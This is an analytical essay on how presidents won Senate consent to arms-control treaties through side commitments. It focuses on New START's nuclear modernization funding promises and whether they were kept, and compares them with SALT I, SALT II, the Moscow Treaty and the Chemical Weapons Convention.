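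Senators could reject the test ban in 1999 and keep everything in the safeguards, but rejecting New START might have put the modernization money at risk. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to two Republican presidents, and Jake Garn, a former Republican senator from Utah, argued in an article quoted by Reif that the treaty gave Democrats who usually disliked nuclear programmes a reason to fund them. They warned that rejecting it might break that consensus and "result in no modernization of our forces". Obama never formally made the money depend on ratification, so senators had to judge whether it would survive a no vote.

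### The appropriators' letters

A president can request money, but only Congress can appropriate it. The money for warheads was in the Energy Department's budget, so it could count as civilian spending when Congress or the president decided to save money outside defence.

On 16 December four members of the Appropriations Committee wrote to Obama about this. Daniel Inouye of Hawaii and Thad Cochran of Mississippi were its senior Democrat and senior Republican. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, and Alexander sat on the subcommittee that handled the weapons complex. They declared their support for the treaty and for full funding of the November plan, and called modernization "a long-term commitment by each of us". In return they asked for three things:

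- that Obama include the plan's sums in his future budget requests;
- that he treat the money as defence spending, exempt from any limit on non-defence programmes;
- that he send Congress an updated Section 1251 report with each budget.

Obama replied on 20 December. He promised the annual updates and said that, if he limited non-defence spending, he would consider the modernization money "on the same basis as defense spending". He also promised to pursue the programmes "for as long as I am President".

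One letter came from a president who would request the money, and the other from four senators with unusual influence over whether Congress provided it. Kyl relied on the senators' letter when he proposed giving the weapons complex several years' money in advance. He answered the objection that appropriators might later take back unspent money by saying that these four had committed themselves and were trustworthy. Alexander, one of the four, claimed only that the two letters made the plan "more likely to become a reality".

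Both promises had gaps. Treating the money like defence spending would not protect it if Congress cut defence too. The plan ran through 2020, but Obama would leave office by January 2017. The House also had to approve every appropriation, yet none of its members signed the letter. The later dispute over funding was partly about these gaps.

### The missile-defence assurance

Some Republicans feared that New START would restrict missile defence, a concern that money for warheads did not address. The treaty's only direct limit on missile defence is a ban on converting launchers between offensive missiles and missile-defence interceptors, according to *Senate Executive Report 111-6*. Five former Republican secretaries of state wrote that American commanders did not want to do this, because building new launchers for defence was cheaper and more effective.

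The preamble caused more trouble because it recognises an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms that will become more important as offensive arms decline. On signing the treaty, Russia added its own statement that a large enough build-up of American defences could justify withdrawal. Senator John McCain of Arizona proposed striking the sentence about the interrelationship. The Senate defeated his amendment, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *42 GOP amendments offered to New START* (2010) records. If it had passed, the administration would have had to renegotiate the text with Moscow.

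Instead, Obama assured Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, in a letter on 18 December that he planned to deploy all four phases of a missile-defence system in Europe. The early phases would protect allies from shorter-range missiles, and the last would also help defend the United States against missiles from Iran. Obama promised to take "every action available to me" to support all four phases if Congress funded them, but added that new technology or changes in the threat could alter the later ones.

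Like Kennedy's letter in 1963, this one mostly restated existing policy. Obama had announced the European system in September 2009, and 30 interceptors were already in place in Alaska and California. The letter created no new programme, but it gave senators a written promise to cite.

On 22 December McCain, Lieberman and Corker put the assurance into the resolution of ratification through an amendment, whose debate appears in the Congressional Record's *Amendment No. 4904* (2010). It required the president to certify that the United States would continue to develop and deploy missile defences, and to tell Russia so when the two governments exchanged their ratification documents. This was a side commitment about American conduct. The amendment also interpreted the treaty itself, through an understanding that the preamble created no legal obligation. The Senate adopted the amendment by voice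 vote, according to Isaacs and Reif.

McCain called his own amendment helpful but insufficient. Russian leaders were still saying in public that they would respond to better American defences, and he could find no statement in which any of them accepted the Senate's position. Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, worried more that the United States might build defences against Iran more slowly to keep Russia in the treaty, as he told the Senate in remarks printed in the Congressional Record. The new condition could not rule this out, because it required the president to state a policy but did not set a number of interceptors or a date.

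### What the resolution required

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved its version of the resolution, the *New START Treaty Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, on 16 September by 14 votes to 4. This version already contained the condition on funding the ten-year plan. Senators added three conditions on modernization and missile defence during the floor debate. The final text appears in the Congressional Record.

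| Provision | Subject | What the president had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 9, first part | Laboratories, factories and funding at the plan's levels or above | Nothing; it gives the Senate's opinion |
| Condition 9, second part | A funding shortfall, or costs above the plan | Report to Congress within 60 days |
| Condition 11 | Bombers, missiles, submarines and the rocket motor industry | Certify that he intended to modernize or replace the weapons and maintain the industry |
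| Condition 13 | Two new buildings for plutonium and uranium work | Certify that he intended to speed up their design and then request full funding |
| Condition 14 | Missile defence | Certify that continued development and deployment was American policy, and tell Russia |
| Declaration 12 | Replacement of delivery systems | Nothing; it gives the Senate's opinion |

None of these provisions required Congress or the president to spend money. Condition 13 came closest because it concerned a budget request, but it required the president only to certify an intention. Obama made the certifications on 2 February 2011 in the White House's *Message from the President on the New START Treaty* (2011), which follows the Senate's wording closely and begins two paragraphs with "I intend to". With that message, he had met all the literal requirements of conditions 11 and 13.

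The reporting duty in condition 9 lasted longer and covered rising costs as well as funding shortfalls. A report could embarrass a president who neglected the plan, but it did not require him to withdraw from the treaty or require Congress to fund the plan.

The final resolution does not include the annual update of the Section 1251 report, though Kyl and Alexander both wanted it there and Kyl said the administration had agreed to it. Within the treaty bargain, the updates depended on Obama's letter of 20 December.

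### How Kyl's amendment became weaker

Condition 13 was originally stronger. It concerned the Chemistry and Metallurgy Research Replacement building at Los Alamos, for work on plutonium, and the Uranium Processing Facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They were to replace buildings, some of which dated from the 1940s. Kyl said that rain was disrupting work in the old Los Alamos building, so the government had to put a new roof on it even though it planned to abandon the building in 10 or 12 years.

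Kerry estimated that each new building would cost between $4 billion and $6 billion. The November plan projected only about $7 billion to $8 billion for both through 2020, partly because it moved their completion from 2020 to 2023 and 2024. Kyl objected strongly to this delay, saying that the armed forces needed the buildings by 2020 to refurbish some warheads on time and that keeping the old facilities open cost about $200 million a year.

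Kyl's amendment, as first filed and printed in the Congressional Record, covered much more than the two buildings. It required annual updates with the laboratory directors' written judgments, unchanged. It also added an understanding that failure to fund the modernization plan "would constitute a basis for United States withdrawal" from the treaty. This clause would have tied the money directly to the treaty, and Russia would have received it with the ratification documents. But it might have given the treaty's opponents in Congress a reason to withhold the money. Kyl had dropped the clause by 22 December, although Thune still described it to the Senate as part of the amendment.

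In his next version, Kyl asked the president to certify that he would accelerate the design of the buildings and request "advanced funding, including on a multi-year basis". Kyl compared this with the way the Pentagon buys aircraft carriers. If builders had several years' funding, they could work faster when possible, without waiting for the next annual appropriation.

Kerry answered that haste was dangerous in plants that would handle hazardous materials, and that new engineers would take too long to become useful. He added that spending large sums early could take money from warhead refurbishment. He also did not want another hurdle to the treaty's entry into force, and he pointed out that requiring a president to request the money would not ensure that he received it.

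The agreed wording added qualifiers, so that the president would accelerate design "to the extent possible" and request full funding, on a multi-year basis "as appropriate". The Senate adopted the amendment, and Kyl conceded that it did not reduce the president's flexibility. In the Congressional Record (2010), he said that how and when to request the funds "remains his decision".

### How Kyl, Corker and Alexander voted

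Kyl secured most of the modernization terms but still voted against the treaty. He argued that modernization was "independent of the ratification of the treaty" and that the country had to pay for it either way. In his view, the money removed an objection to the treaty but gave him no reason to support it. He also considered the plan unfinished, with rising costs, later completion dates and more than $2 billion in maintenance problems that it would not fix within ten years.

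Alexander agreed that the country needed modernization with or without the treaty, but he drew a different conclusion. He would not have supported cuts that left the United States with "a collection of wet matches", and the plan convinced him that the remaining weapons would work. He could then decide his vote on other grounds, and he cited the number of warheads the country would keep, the inspections in Russia, military leaders' advice on missile defence and the support of the last six Republican secretaries of state.

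The promises were a larger part of the treaty's appeal for Corker. He noted that the money would also serve about 3,500 warheads outside the limit on deployed weapons, and said he could call New START the "Missile Defense and Nuclear Modernization Act of 2010". Corker and Alexander also had a local interest that Kyl lacked, because one of the two new buildings would be in Tennessee. This makes it harder to tell how much the national plan alone persuaded them.

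Both Tennessee senators praised Kyl at length for obtaining the commitments. They had learned from his demands what an expert thought the weapons complex needed, and could judge the administration's response without waiting for him to endorse the treaty. Johnny Isakson of Georgia said the amendments had "buttoned down" the two contentious points, missile defence and modernization. David Vitter of Louisiana also thanked Kyl but considered the progress on modernization inadequate. He voted no, citing missile defence, verification and Russia's advantage in shorter-range weapons as well.

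On 21 December, 67 senators voted to end the debate, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Senate vote on Cloture (ending debate) on New START* (2010). The next day the Senate consented to the treaty by 71 to 26. All 58 Democrats and independents voted yes, so the treaty needed seven Republican votes and received 13. Of the 41 senators who had signed the December 2009 letter, 13 voted for the treaty, 25 voted against it and three were absent.

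## Were the New START promises kept, and could senators enforce them?

The Senate consented to New START in a single vote on 22 December 2010. The money promised in return depended on ten annual budgets, which two presidents would request and five later Congresses would vote on. No senator could take back a vote once Obama had ratified the treaty, so those who had relied on the modernization plan needed another way to hold the government to it.

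New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. Six days later Hal Rogers, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, introduced a spending bill that would have given the weapons complex $312.4 million less than Obama had requested for that fiscal year. Congress restored part of the money but provided less than the plan called for, according to Reif (2013), in *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding*.

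### Funding from 2011 to 2020

The projections below come from the *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010), the revised Section 1251 report. Most of the later amounts come from Woolf (2019), in *Energy and Water Development Appropriations*. All figures are in billions of dollars, unadjusted for inflation. Entries without an amount are based on the comparison in the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations* (2022).

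| Fiscal year | Projected | Requested | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.0 | 7.0 | Below plan |
| 2012 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 |
| 2013 | 7.9 | 7.6 | Below plan |
| 2014 | 8.4 | About 7.9 | Below plan |
| 2015 | 8.7 | Not above plan | Below plan |
| 2016 | 8.9 | Not above plan | About 8.8 |
| 2017 | 8.9–9.0 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| 2018 | 9.2–9.3 | 10.2 | 10.6 |
| 2019 | 9.4–9.6 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 2020 | 9.4–9.8 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

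Congress provided less money than planned for six years, then more than planned for the next four. The dispute over broken promises began in the second year, when nobody could know that the money would eventually come.

### The quarrel of 2012

For fiscal year 2012, Obama requested the full $7.6 billion in the plan. Collina reports in *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties* that Congress appropriated $416 million less. House Republicans had first proposed cutting almost $600 million.

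In August 2011 Congress passed the Budget Control Act, a bipartisan deficit-reduction law that led the Pentagon to plan for $487 billion less budget growth over ten years. The following February Obama requested $7.6 billion for the weapons complex for fiscal year 2013, although the plan had called for $7.9 billion. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2012), Senator Kyl put the gap at $372 million and expected it to reach $4.3 billion over five years.

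That was slightly more than the administration had added in November 2010. Kyl told the Senate that General Chilton and a senior Pentagon official had flown to Phoenix that month to tell him, "You were right. We were wrong." If his account is accurate, the administration had accepted that the earlier budget was too small and was now returning to that budget.

The same request included no money to construct the Los Alamos plutonium building and delayed the work by at least five years. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama, who had voted against the treaty, said the delay would prevent the complex from making the 50 to 80 pits (plutonium warhead cores) a year that the Pentagon required. Tom D'Agostino, who still ran the complex, replied that it could already make 10 to 20 a year, which was enough for the next decade, and that using existing buildings would save $1.3 billion over five years. The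 Arms Control Association's *GOP Raps Obama on Nuclear Budget*, which reports the exchange, also cites a National Academy of Sciences panel that thought engineers could modify an existing Los Alamos plant at "relatively modest" cost to make at least 40.

D'Agostino also cited a new analysis, which found that a newly opened laboratory building at Los Alamos could handle close to 40 grams of plutonium at a time, instead of 6 to 8. The finding supports his claim that the delay was tolerable, but the timing suggests that money mattered more. Reif, who defended the administration, attributed the delay partly to rising costs for the B61 bomb and the uranium building at Oak Ridge, which crowded out the Los Alamos project.

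The administration asked for $340 million for Oak Ridge, in Senator Corker's home state of Tennessee, which was $180 million more than the year before. Tennessee therefore gained from the decision to build one facility first, yet Corker criticized that decision more angrily than any other supporter of the treaty. Local interest is unlikely to explain his complaint.

### Did the administration break its word?

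Kyl said the budget "breaks that commitment to the Senate". Corker and Senator Isakson asked for a hearing, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held on 21 June 2012 and published as *Implementation of the New START Treaty, and Related Matters* (2012). Corker asked D'Agostino whether the administration had honoured the deal. D'Agostino said "Yes, absolutely" and pointed to the 2012 request. Corker answered that the president had not requested the money that year.

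Defenders of the administration replied that the figures had always been projections. The November 2010 update supports them, since it stated that the numbers were not "fixed in stone" and that officials would adjust them every year. But the update also committed the administration to "fully fund" both new buildings without taking money from the care of existing warheads. Senators should have seen from its cost ranges, $3.7 billion to $5.8 billion for Los Alamos and $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion for Oak Ridge, that the administration might not be able to do both.

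Senator Kerry blamed the House, and he was right about fiscal year 2012, when the president had asked for everything in the plan. His argument does not apply to fiscal year 2013, when the president himself asked for less than the plan called for.

The Budget Control Act is a better defence of the 2013 request. Senator Ben Nelson, a Nebraska Democrat, called a shortfall of 4 percent reasonable in the circumstances. The Arms Control Association's *Reality Check* (2012) argued that under the new limits the complex could not build two facilities, costing about $6 billion each, at the same time. Obama's promise to treat the modernization money like defence spending did not protect it once defence spending fell.

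The formal certifications also gave Obama flexibility, because they promised a request for full funding only once the buildings' design was complete. The administration deferred the Los Alamos building before engineers had finished designing it, so that condition was never met. *Off to a Bad Start* (Inhofe and Corker, 2013) says that Obama also committed, in his message to the Senate, to having the building in operation by 2021. The passage from that message that Kyl read to the Senate contains no date.

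Obama thus kept the literal terms of the certifications but departed from the plan senators had in mind when they accepted them. Madelyn Creedon, an assistant secretary of defence, denied at the hearing that the administration had acted in "bad faith". The record contains no evidence that Obama intended in 2010 to abandon the plan, and he requested the full amount in the first budget after the vote. Corker suspected that officials were moving slowly because the president hoped to cut the arsenal further and would then need less. D'Agostino answered that the country would need the facilities even if it had only one warhead.

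Corker's complaint about a lack of effort was better supported. He said the administration had given "no help whatsoever" when Congress was dividing up the money. Congress had also authorised the Pentagon to transfer $125 million to the weapons complex in fiscal year 2012, but it had not done so. Creedon said officials had not identified a need. The transfer would have covered less than a third of that year's shortfall, but it required no new vote.

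Some of the senators who had made promises also changed their minds. Dianne Feinstein, one of the four appropriators who had committed to the plan in December 2010, told her subcommittee in March 2012 that the reduced request was "more than sufficient". The appropriations committees of both houses then supported the Los Alamos delay.

### The duty to report

Senators had already written one remedy for broken funding promises into the resolution of ratification, which required a report on any shortfall. Congress put a similar requirement into ordinary law in December 2011 and rewrote it in January 2013. The current text is section 494 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

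In each year that New START is in force, the statute requires the president to report a funding shortfall or higher costs within 60 days and to say whether staying in the treaty still serves the national interest, as condition 9 does. The statute measures a shortfall against the November 2010 plan, and the president determines whether one exists. He must also explain the shortfall's effects on the safety and reliability of the nuclear forces, and why the timetable of the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the administration's statement of nuclear policy, no longer applies.

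After sending such a report, the president must give Congress 60 days' notice before reducing the number of deployed warheads, with some exceptions for maintenance and retired weapons. The notice gives opponents time to organise, but the president can make the reductions once the 60 days have passed.

The first use of the Condition 9 remedy was not encouraging, because it forced the administration to explain itself but did not lead it to request more money. Congressional staff believed that the report on the 2012 shortfall was due at the end of February. In March Obama delegated the duty to report to the secretaries of defence and energy, Leon Panetta and Steven Chu, who delivered the report on 5 June. They wrote that the lower request for 2013 met military requirements and that "no additional resources are requested".

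Such a report can still be useful because it puts named officials on record and senators can question them about it, as Corker and Isakson did two weeks later. But the officials who wrote it had approved the budget it assessed, and Congress had not arranged for an independent review of their judgment.

### The House bill

Representative Michael Turner, an Ohio Republican, and seven colleagues introduced a stronger measure, H.R. 4178, on 8 March 2012. It would have denied money for reducing deployed nuclear weapons until Obama certified that modernization was receiving the funds in the plan, tying the treaty's reductions to the promise that had helped win support for them.

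The bill was a flawed means of enforcement because even if the president requested every dollar in the plan, appropriators might cut the request again, as they had for 2012, leaving him unable to certify that the programmes were funded. The House could therefore have stopped the reductions by underfunding the programmes.

The threat would not have been pressing at first, either. The treaty gave the United States until February 2018 to reduce its deployed warheads to 1,550, from 1,737 in mid-2012, and the Pentagon planned to make most of the cuts near the end. Its early work was mainly removing 103 empty missile silos and 47 retired bombers, at a cost of $47 million. But a ban that lasted until 2018 would have put the United States in violation of the treaty.

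D'Agostino told Kerry that keeping extra warheads without extra money would make matters worse, because he would have to take funds from long-term investments to maintain them. Keeping the warheads might therefore have left a senator who wanted new factories with fewer of them.

The House passed an annual defence bill containing language with a similar effect on 18 May, three days after the White House warned that Obama might veto it. The Senate Armed Services Committee declined to include such a link in its own version, finding the connection between modernization and the treaty already "sufficiently established". The defence act that became law in January 2013 rewrote section 494, which relies on reports and notice rather than a ban.

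### Withdrawal from the treaty

The reporting duty raises the possibility of leaving the treaty, but the president decides whether to leave. The first draft of Kyl's 2010 amendment would have made a failure to fund modernization a basis for withdrawal. Even if he had kept that clause, it would have given Obama a reason to withdraw without requiring him to.

Senators who had voted for New START also had reason not to protest by pushing for withdrawal. By June 2012 American teams had made 25 short-notice inspections in Russia, and the two governments had exchanged more than 2,500 notifications about their forces. Administration witnesses testified that Russia was complying. Withdrawal would have ended those inspections over a budget dispute in Washington, and Lugar, who shared Corker's concern about modernization, opposed any attempt to force it for that reason.

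### Corker's warning about future treaties

Corker made a different threat at the hearing, warning that he would now be "very reticent" to support another treaty from Obama, whatever its subject, unless the administration did better on the New START commitments. He could carry out this threat without a majority and without giving up the inspections he had voted for.

The administration had reasons to listen. According to Collina, it wanted a vote on the Law of the Sea convention that year, and might later bring back the test ban treaty or seek approval for a successor to New START. Lugar had lost his primary in May, and Corker was in line to replace him as the committee's senior Republican. Corker also faced a primary challenge in August, so some of his anger may have been meant for voters at home.

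Kerry took the warning seriously. He told Corker and Isakson that "our word is as involved in this as your word", and asked D'Agostino to answer the complaint. But any effect on the budget is hard to find. Obama's request for fiscal year 2014 rose by more than 7 percent, to about $7.9 billion, while the plan had risen to $8.4 billion, so the gap between them was larger than the year before. Meanwhile, the automatic budget cuts known as the sequester had begun, and Inhofe and Corker had heard that the weapons complex would lose another $600 million in 2013.

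A threat to vote against future treaties works only on a president who wants more of them and thinks he can get the other votes he needs. It also puts pressure only on the executive branch. The House appropriators who had cut the 2012 request were not seeking Senate consent to a treaty, so Corker could not pressure them this way.

### The money comes later

Obama's last budget request, for fiscal year 2017, exceeded the 2010 plan. The increases became much larger under President Trump, and in each year from 2017 to 2020 Congress gave the complex slightly more than the president had requested. Congress appropriated about $43.6 billion over those four years, about $6 billion to $7 billion above the projections. That excess is larger than the $4.3 billion five-year gap Kyl had predicted, so the complex probably received at least as much over the decade as the plan had promised.

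None of the remedies explains this increase. The Congressional Research Service attributes the higher requests to policy decisions and growing programme requirements. The Trump administration had its own reasons to want more nuclear spending, and after 2016 Republican senators no longer had to press a reluctant president for it.

The ten-year total also overstates what the money bought. A dollar bought less in 2020 than in 2013, and later spending could not make up for years of delay. Even when spending grew in 2018, the money for overdue maintenance hardly changed. According to press reports cited by the research service, much of the 25 percent increase requested for 2021 would cover cost overruns and mainly keep troubled programmes from falling further behind. In March 2020 Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, then head of the weapons complex, gave the House a list of her main construction and production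 plans, which included the Oak Ridge building and pit production at two sites but not the Los Alamos building that Kyl had fought for.

Spending has continued to climb, reaching $20.38 billion in the final bill for fiscal year 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. Yet in April 2021, after four years of funding above the plan, Kyl said, "we do not have the consensus that ostensibly existed back in 2010". In *Arms Control, Modernization Consensus Gone, Modernization Architect Says*, Leone (2021) reports that Kyl blamed Obama's defence budgets and House appropriators, and called Congress only "somewhat helpful" under Trump.

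Kyl meant the consensus that arms control and a renewed arsenal should go together. By 2021 some House Democrats wanted to delay the new land-based missile, though the chairman of the Armed Services Committee doubted that most of their party would vote for a delay. Kyl's own record complicates his account of the loss of that consensus, since he had accepted the modernization but voted against the treaty. But he was right that the programme would not finish in the 10 to 15 years that its supporters had envisaged.

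### Which forms of promise held

The government most reliably kept its promises to produce documents. Obama signed the certifications within six weeks of the vote, and his secretaries delivered the shortfall report, though late. He had promised annual updates in a letter, and section 1043 of the defence act for fiscal year 2012 soon gave that promise a basis in law. Congress also began to require an annual certification of whether plans for missiles, submarines and bombers were funded at the 2010 levels. Unlike the letter, these statutes could remain in force after Obama left office.

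No document secured the money for more than a year. The Senate's opinion that Congress should fund the plan had no effect on the House, and the statutes used the plan's figures as a standard for reports but appropriated nothing. The nuclear weapons complex received money only through annual appropriations, including an exception Congress made for it in the stopgap law of September 2010. A senator who wanted guaranteed funding had to secure it before voting on the treaty, and even then could secure only a small part of it.

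The government also kept its promises better when someone inside it needed the result. The same had been true after 1963, when underground testing flourished but readiness to test in the atmosphere declined. The armed forces needed refurbished warheads by particular dates, and Obama requested $420 million more in the disputed 2013 budget for work that directly supported the stockpile. The Los Alamos building lost its funding because officials could name other places to do the work.

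For everything else, senators depended on the president's wish to keep their trust, which is strongest when he will need the same senators again. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, an endorser who expects to get only part of what is promised has to ask for more at the start. Corker drew roughly that lesson when he called the dispute "a learning experience for me". He could demand more for the next treaty, even from a president who had nothing to do with the 2013 budget. But that experience is lost when the senators who have it leave office, and by April 2013 Inhofe and Corker were already complaining that new members of Congress did not know the state of the arsenal.

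## Did side commitments decide the votes?

Senator Corker's complaint in 2012 assumed that the modernization plan had won votes for New START. No one can know how the Senate would have voted without the promised funding. But presidents of both parties have brought other arms treaties to the Senate, with stronger or weaker verification and larger or smaller promises, and comparing them gives some idea of what the promises achieved.

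### SALT I and the Pentagon's demands

President Richard Nixon signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites and needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Interim Agreement froze the construction of new missile launchers for five years. It needed only simple majorities in both houses because Nixon submitted it as an executive agreement. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more missiles, though the United States was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

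Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs set their conditions for SALT I late in the process. According to a critique in the archive of the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), they insisted that the agreements were acceptable only with vigorous research, modernization of the permitted forces, and money for the B-1 bomber and a new submarine, later named Trident. In a conversation published by the State Department Office of the Historian, Secretary of State William Rogers warned Nixon that Laird had linked the weapons to ratification "very directly".

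Nixon agreed, and gave up little by doing so. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Kreps and colleagues add that Nixon had requested extra Trident money before the negotiators finished.

Congress was probably under more pressure than the president. Democrats held 55 Senate seats, and the Vietnam War had led to repeated fights over military funding. The secretary of defence told liberal senators who wanted the treaty that it was safe only with two expensive new weapons. The Pentagon seems to have used SALT I in 1972 to get weapons money from Congress, whereas Kyl later used New START to get it from a president.

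The Senate approved each agreement by 88 votes to 2, and the House approved the Interim Agreement by 329 to 7. The weapons can hardly explain the size of those majorities. By January 1972 the administration was already hearing that no more than 20 senators would oppose an agreement, well short of the 34 needed to block a treaty. But that estimate may have assumed that the Chiefs would support the agreements, and it could have changed if they had publicly refused.

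Nixon still tried to win over the hawks. Before the summit he told his aide Alexander Haig to "pick off individual Senators" on the right and assure them that the military supported Nixon. Haig expected trouble from conservative Republicans but noted that they had "nowhere else to go".

Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat who had voted for the test ban in 1963, became the hawks' spokesman. The White House backed his amendment calling for equal limits in the next agreement, and he accepted that promise in place of better terms in this one. Nixon also let Jackson choose the Joint Chiefs' representative for the next talks, Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, according to a history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Soon afterwards, the administration purged the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which advised presidents on such treaties, partly to please the same critics, though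 Kreps and colleagues point out that Nixon was also inclined to do this himself.

### SALT II and Senator Nunn's price

President Jimmy Carter had a harder time. His inaugural address promised a step towards eliminating all nuclear weapons, and he set aside a nearly finished agreement inherited from President Ford. He also cancelled the B-1, one of the weapons that Laird and the Chiefs had made a condition of their support for SALT I. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance called that decision "politically costly" because critics saw it as disarmament without Soviet concessions. The cancellation also gave senators a recent example of a later president dropping a weapon promised in return for an agreement.

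Two days after the elections of November 1978, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, estimated that Carter would have to keep all his existing votes and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. He first won the Chiefs' support with concessions on defence that one Pentagon official called part of a "silent bargaining process".

Carter then needed a hawkish senator to support SALT II. Rowny resigned just before the June 1979 signing summit, and Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. White House staff hoped that the Republican leader, Howard Baker of Tennessee, would sell his support for a "huge and well-publicized price". Baker, who wanted to run for president, came out against the treaty on 27 June.

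That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat with a reputation for knowing military affairs. Senator Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that such a colleague mattered because SALT "hurts your head" and most senators look for somebody they can trust.

Nunn had doubts about verification, but he cared more about the defence budget. In July he said he would support the treaty only in return for substantial increases. Carter had requested real growth of 3 percent, and on 2 August Nunn and two colleagues asked him for at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter had publicly resisted the idea a few days earlier. He also risked losing votes on the left, where three senators had warned him in March against building up the arms that SALT did not cover. Carter conceded part of the increase in October and announced growth of about 4 percent on 12 December.

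This may not have been enough. Five days later Nunn joined 18 other senators in a letter warning that the country was slipping behind the Soviet Union. But he had also voted against releasing a hostile report that Jackson had written for the Armed Services Committee, and people thought he was leaning towards voting for the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved the treaty 9 to 6 in November. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on a vote.

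Kreps and colleagues treat SALT II as a case in which bargaining nearly succeeded. They quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thought the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in "middle to late August". That timing fits their argument poorly, because Carter was still resisting Nunn's figure in August. If Caldwell is right, either the treaty could have passed without the full concession or Carter would have had to make it sooner.

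Carter later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises of higher spending. His remark is good evidence that the treaty raised the defence budget, but it does not establish that a higher budget would have produced 67 votes.

Senators' views of the Soviet Union also mattered, as late 1979 shows most clearly. Carter raised his offer on defence spending while the text of SALT II and the membership of the Senate stayed the same. The treaty's prospects still worsened, first over a Soviet brigade in Cuba, then during the hostage crisis in Iran, and finally with the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Another percentage point of defence spending could not change the minds of senators who had decided that Moscow was dangerous.

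### The Moscow Treaty: weak verification and no opposition

Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty on 24 May 2002. At the time, each country had about 6,000 deployed strategic warheads, and the treaty gave them ten years to cut that number to between 1,700 and 2,200. The treaty was three pages long and had no verification procedures or interim deadlines, as the Arms Control Association noted. The limits applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty expired.

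The Bush administration said inspections under the 1991 START I treaty would be sufficient. Those inspections ended in December 2009, three years before the warhead limit applied.

Among Democrats, Senator Kerry called the agreement "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate ever considered", and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota called it "not much better than nothing". Kerry offered an amendment on verification, which lost by 50 votes to 45. Carl Levin of Michigan offered one requiring the president to consult the Senate before withdrawing, which lost by 50 to 44, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays*. The resolution of ratification required reports on the treaty, including on efforts to improve verification, but its two conditions applied only to the United States.

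On 6 March 2003 the Senate consented by 95 votes to 0. The date and tally come from the official roll call (U.S. Senate, 2003), because Kreps and colleagues also give the tally as 94 to 0 in one place.

Sceptics of the Moscow Treaty voted for it without getting new commitments in return. They preferred a modest treaty to none, so they could not credibly threaten to defeat it. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves U.S.-Russian Treaty to Cut Some Nuclear Weapons* reports that Senator Biden had "many reservations" but feared that a refusal would look like bad faith. In the same article, John Isaacs, who led an arms control group, blamed the Democrats' half-hearted fight partly on the approaching war in Iraq. Bush (2003), in *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Moscow Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions*, thanked Biden and Lugar for delivering a unanimous vote. The closest the administration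 came to a side commitment was its existing pledge of $1 billion in aid for securing Russia's dismantled weapons.

New START is a useful comparison because its limits were similar to the Moscow Treaty's. Its ceiling of 1,550 warheads was lower, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty cut deeper. New START had better verification, with its own inspections, and a larger side commitment, yet 26 senators voted against it.

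Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia in Obama's White House, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have relied on asking senators to "trust us", but that many did not trust Obama to have got the best deal. McFaul had an interest in blaming distrust of the president rather than the terms he had helped negotiate. Russia had also invaded Georgia in 2008, so senators under Obama were responding to a change in Russia as well as a change of president.

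### The test limits of 1974 and 1976

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty reached a vote only after negotiators had rewritten their verification rules. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the new protocols on 1 June 1990, and Bush sent them to the Senate on 28 June. Boren (1990), in *The Senate Intelligence Committee's Report on U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance*, told colleagues that his committee had followed the talks closely since 1988. The committee prepared a classified report of more than 100 pages on topics including how the Soviet Union might evade the limits and how well the United States could detect evasion. The Senate consented on 25 September by 98 votes to 0.

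The safeguards the Senate attached to its consent are unlikely to have decided the votes. The United States had been testing underground and maintaining its laboratories the whole time the treaties were pending. The safeguards had also become milder than those the Joint Chiefs demanded in 1963. Verification and the relationship with Moscow, by contrast, had changed by 1990.

Those two changes happened together, so their effects are impossible to separate in this case. The Senate also never voted on the treaties in their original form, and it might have approved them earlier if a president had pressed for it.

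### Did Helms trade the chemical weapons treaty for a reorganization?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections to check compliance. President George H. W. Bush signed it in January 1993, days before he left office, so President Clinton had to win the Senate votes for it. He also had to overcome the opposition of Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee.

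On 29 January 1997 Helms wrote to Trent Lott, the majority leader, that "top Republican priorities" should come before the convention. These included reform of the United Nations and a reorganization of the State Department, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Helms Plans To Use Chemical-Arms Ban As Bargaining Chip* (1997). On 18 April the administration announced that the State Department would absorb the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the U.S. Information Agency, which ran American broadcasting and cultural programmes abroad. Government Executive's *State to Swallow USIA, ACDA* (1997) reported both the plan and Helms's threat to block ratification without one. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26.

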